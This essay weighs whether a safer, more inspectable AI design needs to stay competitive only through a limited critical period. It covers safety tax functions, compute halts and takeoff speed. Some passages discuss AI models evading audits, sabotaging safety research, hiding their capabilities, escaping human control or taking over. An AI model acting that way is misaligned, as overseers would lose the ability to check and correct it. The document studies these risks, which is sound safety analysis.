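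Still, a developer can evidently stay in business without the best model. The ten best models on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 points of each other, which is less than five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. DeLong suggests in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that the market is no longer winner-take-all if the top model's advantage has shrunk as much as it appears to have.

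The limited-time reply, however, depends on the leading developers adopting the safer design, not just on the design finding a market. Open-weight models have found plenty of users, but that hasn't stopped anyone from building more capable closed models. A safer design that sold just as well might leave the most dangerous systems in use, and they would still arrive months before the safer design could match them.

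## Is there a limited critical period, and what would end it?

A safer design that trails its competitors by a few months could still serve its purpose if the danger passed before developers abandoned the design. The limited-time reply assumes that the danger will pass. Some writers have described how it might, while others doubt that AI will have a distinct dangerous period.

### The acute risk period

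MIRI calls the dangerous stretch the "acute risk period". In a fundraising post from the time when Soares was its executive director, MIRI (2017) starts from a good long-run future and works backwards, asking at each step what most likely led there. In order of time, the story runs:

1. Researchers steer the field early towards designs that people can understand and align.
2. A careful and trustworthy project gets far enough ahead of its rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety.
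3. It builds an AGI (an AI with roughly human-level general ability) that has only the capabilities it needs to end the acute risk period.
4. The AGI carries out a small set of science and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that ends the period.
5. In the stable period that follows, people solve the rest of the alignment problem and work out what kind of future they want.

MIRI thinks several future technologies could end the critical period but doesn't name them. It prioritizes ending the danger because it expects irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically wrong if people make them under time pressure.

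*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects two misreadings of this list. The list describes what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI wasn't planning to build the AGI itself. Building a weak system also doesn't excuse developers from working hard on safety, because a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out much smarter than they intended. The reason to keep capabilities to a minimum is that each extra one is another thing to align and another that can go wrong.

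MIRI's position is close to the limited-time reply. MIRI wants a design whose developers can explain what every part is doing, and it needs that design for only one job. Such a system wouldn't have to win customers, and it could be very bad at most of the things people buy AI for.

Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to end the danger. If AI can cause a catastrophe at a lower level of capability than that, the safer design has to advance from the lower level to the higher one while its rivals are already dangerous. A system that is safe because it can't do much won't help end the danger.

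MIRI also expected that most kinds of AGI would take years to align if developers started only after building them. Its leading figures have since become more pessimistic. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should pursue ways of enhancing human intelligence instead. So Soares, who led MIRI when it described ending the danger with a minimal AI, does not recommend trying this now.

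### How much safety each level of capability needs

Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions give a more general way to ask whether the danger ends. He builds them up in steps, for any technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful:

1. For each level of capability C, ask what level of safety S developers need to avert the risk. If they can solve the problem once, S rises and then levels off. If the problem keeps recurring, S keeps climbing.
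2. Measure both levels by the total investment it takes to reach them, in dollars or researcher-months.
3. Divide one by the other to get the safety tax, `t(C) = S(C)/C`. A tax of 10% means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar on capabilities.
4. Plot the tax against capability on logarithmic scales, because investment may grow by orders of magnitude from one era of the technology to the next.

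Most real problems combine parts that can be solved once with parts that need continuing effort or resources. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals, but they always use a little extra capacity. Computer security work never ends, yet many individual vulnerabilities can be fixed completely.

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety effort a technology needs to typically peak partway through its development. A weak technology needs little safety work. Once it is mature, the safety research is done and developers only have to apply what they already know. Somewhere in between, they have to do the research as well. He allows that there could be several peaks, or no peak higher than the long-run level.

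He then lists four things that make it hard for people to coordinate on paying enough, tentatively in order of importance: how high the tax peaks, how suddenly it rises, how long the peak lasts, and its long-run level. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one of a thousand times the spending on capabilities would take very serious coordination. Suddenness matters because after a big jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while. A short peak is probably easier to pay for than a long one.

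The long-run level of the safety tax matters most to the argument that a safer design must stay competitive only for a limited time. Suppose, in an example with invented figures, that developers will voluntarily accept a safety tax of up to 10%.

| Stage | Tax if the problem is mostly solved | Tax if the problem keeps recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Early human-level AI | 5% | 5% |
| Mild superintelligence | 60% | 60% |
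| Moderate superintelligence | 40% | 50% |
| Strong superintelligence | 8% | 30% |
| Long run | 2% | 25% |

In both cases, the danger begins when the tax rises above 10%. If the problem is mostly solved, the danger ends without enforcement once AI is strongly superintelligent. If the problem keeps recurring, the tax never falls back to a level that developers will accept voluntarily, and the danger ends only if somebody forces them to keep accepting a tax that is 25% in the long run.

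These have to be the taxes on whatever design developers are using. After a general method overtakes the safer design, the general method's tax is the one that counts. A readable design might have a very low tax in the long run, but that won't protect anyone if developers have stopped using it.

"Safe" is also a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt draws a family of curves, each for a different tolerance of risk. A small yearly risk can still add up to an unacceptable one. At 1% a year, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 69 years, and even at 0.1% a year, the chance over a century is about 10%. For the danger to end, the yearly risk has to become tiny or keep falling.

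Cotton-Barratt guesses that AI's safety tax peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, partly because he thinks AI only about as capable as people would struggle to take control. It would have to build up its own power base, run a large research lab in secret, or hide inside a company that was looking for it. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, he expects earlier systems to have worked out much of how to supervise and align smarter ones.

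AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. Capabilities research could be easier to automate than safety research because its progress is probably easier to measure. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are safer. Replying to Cotton-Barratt, one reader put the chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40%, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt answered that his argument needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can test yet. He thinks developers could train for this on simpler questions whose answers they already know.

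He also points out that AI, unlike other technologies, can change its own safety tax. AI can do safety research and might help people coordinate, whereas better solar panels don't help anyone sign a treaty. A safer design that developers used before the peak could therefore lower the peak, even if they abandoned the design soon afterwards. This is probably the best reason to think a temporary advantage could have lasting value.

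### Handing safety research to AI

A handoff is when people trust AI systems to do most of the work of making their successors safe. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes one way to reach that point, which it compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model with roughly the abilities of a human expert, then audit it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal signals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

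The essay argues that a model at this level would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good methods at once, but that each new attempt also favours models that happen to get past the tests. Developers might be able to repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if they had excellent versions of all the methods, but if they had only two or three methods, a handful of attempts could produce a dangerous model that passes.

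The approach also has a limit, because systems that reason much better than people could find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of. Anthropic answers that, by then, expert-level AI should be able to automate large parts of safety research. This requires that the AI not sabotage the research or hide what it can do. If developers can't tell whether it does either, they can't rely on their best tools, and if they trust it wrongly, they may never notice the damage. The plan also requires competitors and regulators to allow enough time for the work.

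Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives reasons to doubt that current models are ready to automate alignment research. Users have found that models overlook glaring problems in their own work, then identify them at once when asked. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research blames this partly on reinforcement learning, which can penalise a model for pointing out its own mistakes. If such a model helps to train the next one, it may pass on its blind spots. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, says that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence of how a more capable system would behave when working independently. Even Leike, who is optimistic about automating alignment research, says that alignment is still in "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman.

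A safer design could be useful for safety research without competing for customers. It would need to do research at about the level of a human expert, but it could be slow and expensive, since Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be acceptable for this work. If people could inspect its reasoning, they would also have another independent check on whether to trust it.

However, an AI built on the safer design has to find a way to make a general method safe before that method overtakes it. If it can only design better versions of itself, general methods will overtake those too, and the danger will return each time. So an AI with a lot of engineered structure would have to work out how to make systems quite unlike itself safe, while its rivals might be speeding up capabilities research, and the time it had would depend on takeoff speed.

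### A lasting halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) from MIRI's technical governance team propose stopping the growth in capabilities instead. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOPs, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times as much compute as the ban would allow. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement might last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

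A smaller coalition would gain much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without making anyone else pause, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

One step in the standard argument against safer designs is that computing power will keep growing. A cap on compute removes that step, so a structured design with a crossover well above 10^24 FLOPs could stay ahead for as long as the cap held.

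A design that gets more capability out of limited compute would also be a problem for the agreement, because it would undermine the cap on compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason, and might extend the restrictions to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. If a structured design worked very well, the coalition might ban it too.

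A halt would require less of a safer design than the other proposed endings. The design could help verify compliance, or be useful enough that governments feel they can do without more powerful AI. Existing general models might do this just as well, so a halt may not need a safer design.

A halt also postpones the danger without removing it. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, developers could have more chips than before and still not know how to use them safely. Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until people can build superintelligence safely, so someone would have to work out how to do that during the halt. They acknowledge that the political will for an agreement doesn't exist yet and that further advances in AI could make an agreement less effective.

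*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* considers work on making AI safe, particularly on automated alignment researchers, extremely worthwhile alongside efforts to restrain capabilities. A halt would then allow enough time for a handoff, giving an inspectable research system years to finish its work.

### A leader that stops its rivals

MIRI's 2017 story allows for a more aggressive ending, in which the leading project uses its AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe what that would take if the rival were another great power. They see three ways for a country to win an AI arms race permanently. It could conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and keep watch to make sure it never recovered, or threaten annihilation credibly enough that the rival submitted permanently.

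They consider such an attack on a peaceful competitor a moral abomination and doubt it would work. Many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the United States and Russia, aren't networked, so AI may not be able to disable them. A country that expected its rival to acquire a decisive weapon might also strike first.

The leader would have little time, because knowledge about AI spreads easily. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. According to Arbel and Tokson, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed four months later that it had mastered the approach, partly because o1 had proved that it worked. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Self-improving AI might create a more durable lead, but they expect diminishing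 returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

This ending requires far more of a safer design than the others do, because the design would have to beat every rival at whatever abilities decided the contest, not just come close to the best alternative. The top model typically keeps its place for about seven weeks, so even a modest safety tax could make the leader miss its chance. If the leader did succeed, it would have to keep preventing others from using enough compute to overtake it.

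Everyone else would then depend on the leader's intentions. MIRI's conditions for the project included trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

### Doubts about a distinct period

All of these endings assume that people can tell the time when AI is dangerous from the time afterwards. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks they won't be able to. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would reach AGI-level technical abilities within two to four years. But because its abilities are uneven, and many companies and countries are putting it to use at different speeds, he suspects that people will recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions.

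Barak expects that by the time AI is a superhuman safety researcher, society will be using it widely, including where it could do great harm. If he is right, there will be no safe period in which to hand safety research over to AI. He also doubts that an AI scientist could solve the problem with one brilliant insight, because adopting safety measures takes time. For example, researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020. He would rather developers always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their compute on safety than do safety work first and everything else later.

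Barak also argues that a misaligned AI's power matters only in relation to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks humanity could likewise survive an unaligned superintelligence if the aligned ones had enough of an advantage.

This view weakens the limited-time reply. Barak suggests measuring intelligence roughly in units of compute. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much compute as attackers, but use a safer design that needs ten times as much for the same performance. Their advantage shrinks to tenfold. If the design needs 100 times as much, the advantage disappears. Defenders need an advantage for as long as there are attackers, so the safer design must never fall too far behind. One reader objected that the number of people a single malicious person can kill seems to grow with technology.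 In that case, defenders might need an ever larger advantage.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden, dangerous transition. They argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread over decades, as electricity's did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after the first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Self-driving cars have taken over two decades to develop, partly because nobody can safely let a car learn from millions of crashes.

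Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is encouraging for inspectable AI. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as by predicting crime or insurance claims. Most used simple statistical models with a few hand-chosen inputs, and none used transformers. Complex models are harder to test, and their failures can be serious. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. So where mistakes can do serious harm, simple designs have stayed in use for decades after more powerful ones became available. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bitter lesson as an observation about AI methods, but think it has never been close to true of finished products.

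If AI spreads slowly and its risks come mainly from deployment, a safer design has much longer to prove itself, and there may be no single critical period for it to survive. Regulators would deal with each use of AI as it arose. A hospital can take years to adopt a new system, but that delay wouldn't slow down an AI that caused harm from inside the company developing it.

Arbel and Tokson's claim that the AI race has no finish line is a weaker objection, because competition can continue after most of the danger has gone. Countries accumulate military AI with no fixed endpoint, so nobody can count on winning and then relaxing. But airlines still compete too, and Barak notes that only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident. It took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100. Airlines still pay for safety, but they can afford it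 and regulators require it.

The limited-time reply can therefore hold without a clear end point or AGI moment, as long as the tax eventually becomes small enough for developers to accept or someone enforces it. Barak's doubts still create a practical difficulty, because if nobody can tell when the dangerous period is over, developers won't know when they can safely replace the safer design with a general method.

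### Will the advantage come at the right time?

Even if the critical period has a clear end, a structured design might lose its short-run advantage before the period begins. This is because AI will probably become most dangerous when compute is far more abundant than it was when the designers chose the structure.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year for both a new design and its rivals, 100-fold headroom lasts about 20 months. If the critical period starts in two years, the design loses its lead about four months before the period begins. It would need about 225-fold headroom to still lead on the first day, and about 50,000-fold to stay ahead through a critical period of two years.

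Safeguarded AI, a British research programme led by davidad, has already run into a version of this problem. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) described it as a £59 million programme to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to develop "gatekeeper" AI that could identify and reduce the risks from other AI agents. Part of the money was for a team that would develop the specialised machine learning the programme needed.

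In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had cancelled the competition to choose this team. davidad said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear in general models. The programme had published its original plan in early 2024, so its case for specialised AI lasted less than two years.

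ARIA stopped before anyone had built the full system, so we don't know how well it would have performed. The decision rested on a forecast by the programme's director. Still, he had more reason than most people to want the specialised design to succeed, and he concluded that it probably wouldn't be worth the money.

The programme kept some of its engineered structure but moved it elsewhere. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the programme's current director, describes moving £18 million from machine learning to software tools. Under the new plan, general AI agents will write programs, models and proofs, and a small piece of trusted software will check the proofs. Finding a proof may take an enormous amount of computation, but checking one takes much less.

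A proof checker doesn't compete with the general model, because it never has to find the proof. The same checker can check the work of a better model later. This seems the most promising way around the timing problem, since the part that provides safety keeps its value as compute grows.

Proof checking covers only what people can state formally. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions behind them. If engineers forget to specify that a power grid must survive a heatwave, a perfect proof won't protect the grid from one. The checker also can't stop a developer from using the general model without the checker. The original programme hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann thinks a timely agreement has become less likely, and the programme now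 focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Designers who want structure inside the AI itself could try to start again at each new scale, so that a design from 2028 is competitive for a short time after one from 2026 no longer is. But it takes time to build a design and more time to establish that it is safe. If a design has 100-fold headroom when work begins, that headroom lasts 20 months, and if the work takes a year, only eight months are left. Covering a five-year critical period would take eight such designs in a row, with several teams working at once, and people would need to learn to trust each one. The designers could aim for the scale they expect to have when they finish, but they couldn't test the design at that scale beforehand.

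AI might shorten the work. If it cut the year to three months, each design would have 17 months of useful lead, and four designs would be enough. But the same AI could help the designers' rivals improve their general methods, which would use up the headroom faster.

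## How does takeoff speed change the answer?

A fast takeoff both helps and hurts the argument that a safer design must stay competitive only through the critical period. A structured design loses its lead sooner, but the critical period could also be shorter, and a design that needs more resources trails by fewer months.

We can compare a slow takeoff, in which effective compute keeps growing about 15-fold a year, with a fast one, in which it grows 1,000-fold a year. The 1,000-fold figure is only an assumption. If physical compute still grew fivefold a year, better algorithms would have to cut the compute needed for a given result 200-fold each year. But capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so in the fast case it would rise only about two and a half times as fast as it does today.

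### Headroom runs out at the same stage

Suppose the critical period lasts until effective compute has grown 10,000-fold, because by then AI systems have worked out how to make their successors safe. That takes about 3.4 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about 1.3 years if it grows 1,000-fold a year.

A structured design that enters this period with 100-fold headroom leads for 20 months in the slow case and eight months in the fast one. A general method overtakes it halfway through in both cases, because 100-fold growth takes half as long as 10,000-fold growth. The design needs 10,000-fold headroom to lead until the end at either speed, so a shorter period alone doesn't keep it ahead.

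A fast takeoff makes things worse if the danger can't end until people act. Suppose governments need two years to negotiate and enforce an agreement. In that time, effective compute grows 225-fold in the slow case and a million-fold in the fast one. The same 100-fold headroom lasts for 20 of the 24 months in the slow case, but only eight in the fast one.

The answer may differ from one danger to another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. So a fast takeoff might shorten the critical period for cyberattacks much more than for engineered pandemics.

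### A fixed cost means fewer months behind

A safer design that always needs 100 times as much compute as its rival trails by 20 months in the slow case but only eight in the fast one. A developer with a six-month lead could adopt a design that needs about four times as much compute in the slow case, or about 32 times as much in the fast case, and still be level with its competitors.

This works only if the lead still lasts six months after progress speeds up. It might, if competitors trail because they need six months to copy new methods. But if they trail because they have a quarter of the leader's effective compute, the lead shrinks to about 2.4 months in the fast case, which is still only enough to make up for a safer design that needs up to four times as much compute.

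A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. In the fast case, a design that trailed by ten months, half the slow-case lag, would be about 300-fold behind.

In a faster takeoff, the same gap in capability might also bring a larger gap in power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that when progress accelerates, even companies with fairly similar technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power over the world. Chan and colleagues similarly think a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Part of the problem is that the rest of society doesn't speed up along with AI, so people would have less time to defend against one new kind of attack before the next one arrived.

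Some safety measures take time instead of compute, and this delay puts a developer further behind in a fast takeoff. If a developer audits each model for three months before using it, competitors' effective compute doubles during the audit in the slow case and grows more than fivefold in the fast one. A design that is easy to inspect could offset part of its competitive disadvantage by shortening the audit. In the fast case, cutting the audit to one month would be equivalent to about a threefold saving in compute.

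The table adds a still faster case, in which a single year brings about as much progress as four years do now.

| | 15-fold growth a year | 1,000-fold | 50,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a critical period that spans 10,000-fold growth | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| How long 100-fold headroom lasts | 20 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| How far a design with a 100-fold cost trails | 20 months | 8 months | 5 months |
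| Largest cost that a six-month lead covers | 4-fold | 32-fold | About 220-fold |
| Competitors' progress during a three-month audit | 2-fold | 5.6-fold | 15-fold |

### Whose algorithms improve?

All these figures assume that new algorithms help both designs equally. That assumption matters more in a fast takeoff, because almost all of the extra speed comes from algorithms.

Suppose the 200-fold yearly gain goes only to the general method. A design that starts out needing 100 times as much compute as the general method then needs 20,000 times as much after a year, and its lag grows from eight months to 17. With the exponents from the earlier invented example, a structured design that starts with 100-fold headroom loses its lead in about three months. To keep that headroom steady, it would have to improve its own algorithms about 6,300-fold a year, because its smaller exponent means it gains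 less from each improvement.

AI researchers may well favour general methods, if only because some improvements are easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. It is harder still to check whether a change has made a model easier for people to understand. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of the smallest circuit that can do a task, which at least gives AI researchers a number to improve. But AI researchers might shrink the circuits without making them easier to follow.

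On the other hand, a neglected design probably has more easy improvements left. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. Their employer, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder, people had already made this training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the AI models added only a little. Cunningham and colleagues note that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

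Researchers have already found most of the easy improvements to ordinary transformers. Nobody has put comparable effort into sparse transformers, so AI agents might cut the cost of sparse transformers quickly at first.

A software-driven takeoff could also reverse the economics behind the bitter lesson. Sutton's argument depends on computation becoming cheap while researchers' time stays scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Research effort would then be plentiful and chips scarce, and building knowledge into a system should help most under those conditions.

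Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that past algorithms may have worked best at large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might instead find methods that get more out of small training runs.

But people may not be able to read the structure that AI builds in for efficiency. GPT-6 Astra already kept its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a shorthand it had invented. Developers who want readable designs would have to ask their AI researchers for them and accept any resulting loss of performance.

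### How fast is progress now?

Evidence from late 2026 shows rapid progress and extensive automation, but no clear sign of a takeoff as fast as 1,000-fold a year.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. Chan and colleagues report that this horizon used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take people several months. But METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring of 2026, so we can't use this measure to determine whether progress has sped up since then.

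Epoch AI's capabilities index looks steadier. It began rising faster in 2024, but since September of that year the best score has risen about 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra is close to that trend. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold a year, we would expect a rise of roughly 36 points a year.

AI companies' own figures show automation spreading much faster than that. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

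Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed, and 90% to increase it tenfold. This calculation is crude, since people can move to other tasks and AI can try ideas that people wouldn't have had time for. But it suggests that most of the acceleration would come late, when only a few tasks still needed people.

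### Can AI research feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. For that to happen, better AI must speed up research, and the extra research must improve AI by at least as much again. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

`return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1`

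They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, and fill in the formula as follows:

1. The return to research is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
2. Capability rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.
3. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%.

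They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. At 9%, a one-point improvement in AI leads to roughly another 0.56 points through faster research, then 0.3, and the effect dies away. At 15%, each point would lead to about one more.

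Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. They also think the gain per point is increasing. Research effort may recently have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than algorithms improve, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

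METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose". It lists many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, from data shortages to AI that gets better only at AI research, but it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The steadiness of Epoch AI's index isn't very reassuring either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to describe whether each improvement in AI leads to more or less than one further improvement of the same size. Its model implies that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that rapid progress can also have other causes.

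Chan and colleagues model what would happen once AI did all AI research. Chan's coauthors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the model, software improvements double AI's efficiency in the first 4.5 months. That enlarges the automated workforce, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth takes about five weeks.

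The result depends on how strongly research responds to extra effort. Progress accelerates only if this response, called the returns to research effort, is above 1. The best estimates, from three subfields of AI, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but for two of the three, the 90% intervals extend well below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing quickly and may include gains that came from more chips rather than better software.

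Chan and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, also discuss bottlenecks that their model leaves out. Limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Another bottleneck is training time, since runs can take three months or more. The paper concludes that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it.

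In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the most explosive kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He thinks those models neglect how long each round of the feedback loop takes. If every round required a three-month training run, there could be only four rounds a year, and each would have to multiply effective compute by 5.6 to reach 1,000-fold annual growth. Developers might get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training.

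### What forecasters expect

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and led AI safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he long believed AI would take off relatively gradually. In his Hinton Lectures in autumn 2026, Christiano said he expected much faster progress within a year or two and saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, with some risk even in the next six to 12 months. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he says this is a subjective judgement, not the output of a model.

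If Christiano is right, the critical period may begin before anyone could turn today's research prototypes, such as OpenAI's sparse transformers, into a competitive safer design. In that case, only safety measures that work with existing general models, such as monitoring their chain of thought, would be ready in time.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts more than once. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group expected a smaller boost from AI before that point. A mid-2026 update moved the forecasts slightly earlier. A title in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that by November the group again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

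Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a later start. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), recorded in August, he thought AI might fully automate AI research in 2030 or 2031, and that this could compress four or five years of progress into one. Four years of growth at today's rate would multiply effective compute about 50,000-fold, as in the fastest case in the table above. So a later start could leave several more years to prepare, but the takeoff could still be very fast.

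Others doubt that the takeoff will be so fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) gave it 8%. Tripling today's rate would mean growth of about 3,400-fold a year. But the survey predates most of the automation that AI companies reported in 2026.

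*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) finds good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI development. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence so far, so a safety plan shouldn't depend on takeoff being either fast or slow.

### Early and late acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which would make progress come in spurts rather than accelerate smoothly. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress then slows until AI can improve the other step too.

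Rapid growth in effective compute at the start of the critical period would shorten the lead of a structured design with 100-fold headroom. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold a year until the headroom was gone and 15-fold a year afterwards, the design would lead for eight months and trail for the remaining 20. If the slow growth came first, the design would lead for 20 months and trail for eight.

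Late acceleration is more extreme in Chan and colleagues' model, where the first 100-fold gain takes about 16 months and the next takes less than three. A design with 100-fold headroom would lead for most of the period, then lose its lead just as AI became most capable.

Whether leading for 16 months out of 19 is good enough depends on how the danger builds up. If terrorists keep trying to misuse AI, each month adds roughly the same chance of disaster, so a design with that lead prevents most of the harm. If the main danger is that a more capable model escapes human control, the number of steps in capability matters more than the number of months, and the last three months contain about as many steps as the first 16.

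The limited-time reply therefore needs different conditions for different designs. A design that needs a fixed multiple of the compute benefits from a fast takeoff if the new algorithms improve it too and the leading developer stays several months ahead. Even then, with 1,000-fold growth per year, a six-month lead makes up for only a 32-fold compute disadvantage, while sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much compute. A design that is ahead now but has limited room to improve does better in a slow takeoff, because its designers have more time to build and test a successor.

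The worst case for both is a fast takeoff in which AI researchers improve only general methods and the danger can't end until governments act. This case is easy to imagine because companies have an obvious reason to have their AI researchers work on the methods they already use.

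## What could keep a costly safer design in use for long enough?

Sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary ones, and even in a fast takeoff a six-month lead would cover only about a third of that. Developers might still keep such a design in use if they applied it to very little of their work, if everyone slowed down, or if AI greatly reduced the resources needed to build it. They could also look for safety methods that improve as compute grows, instead of worrying about how long a structured design can last.

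### Using the safer design only for dangerous work

Most of what people ask AI to do could never cause a catastrophe. Nobody needs an inspectable model to correct the spelling in an email. If a developer gives a share f of its work to a design that costs k times as much to run, its total running cost is multiplied by

`1 + f × (k − 1)`

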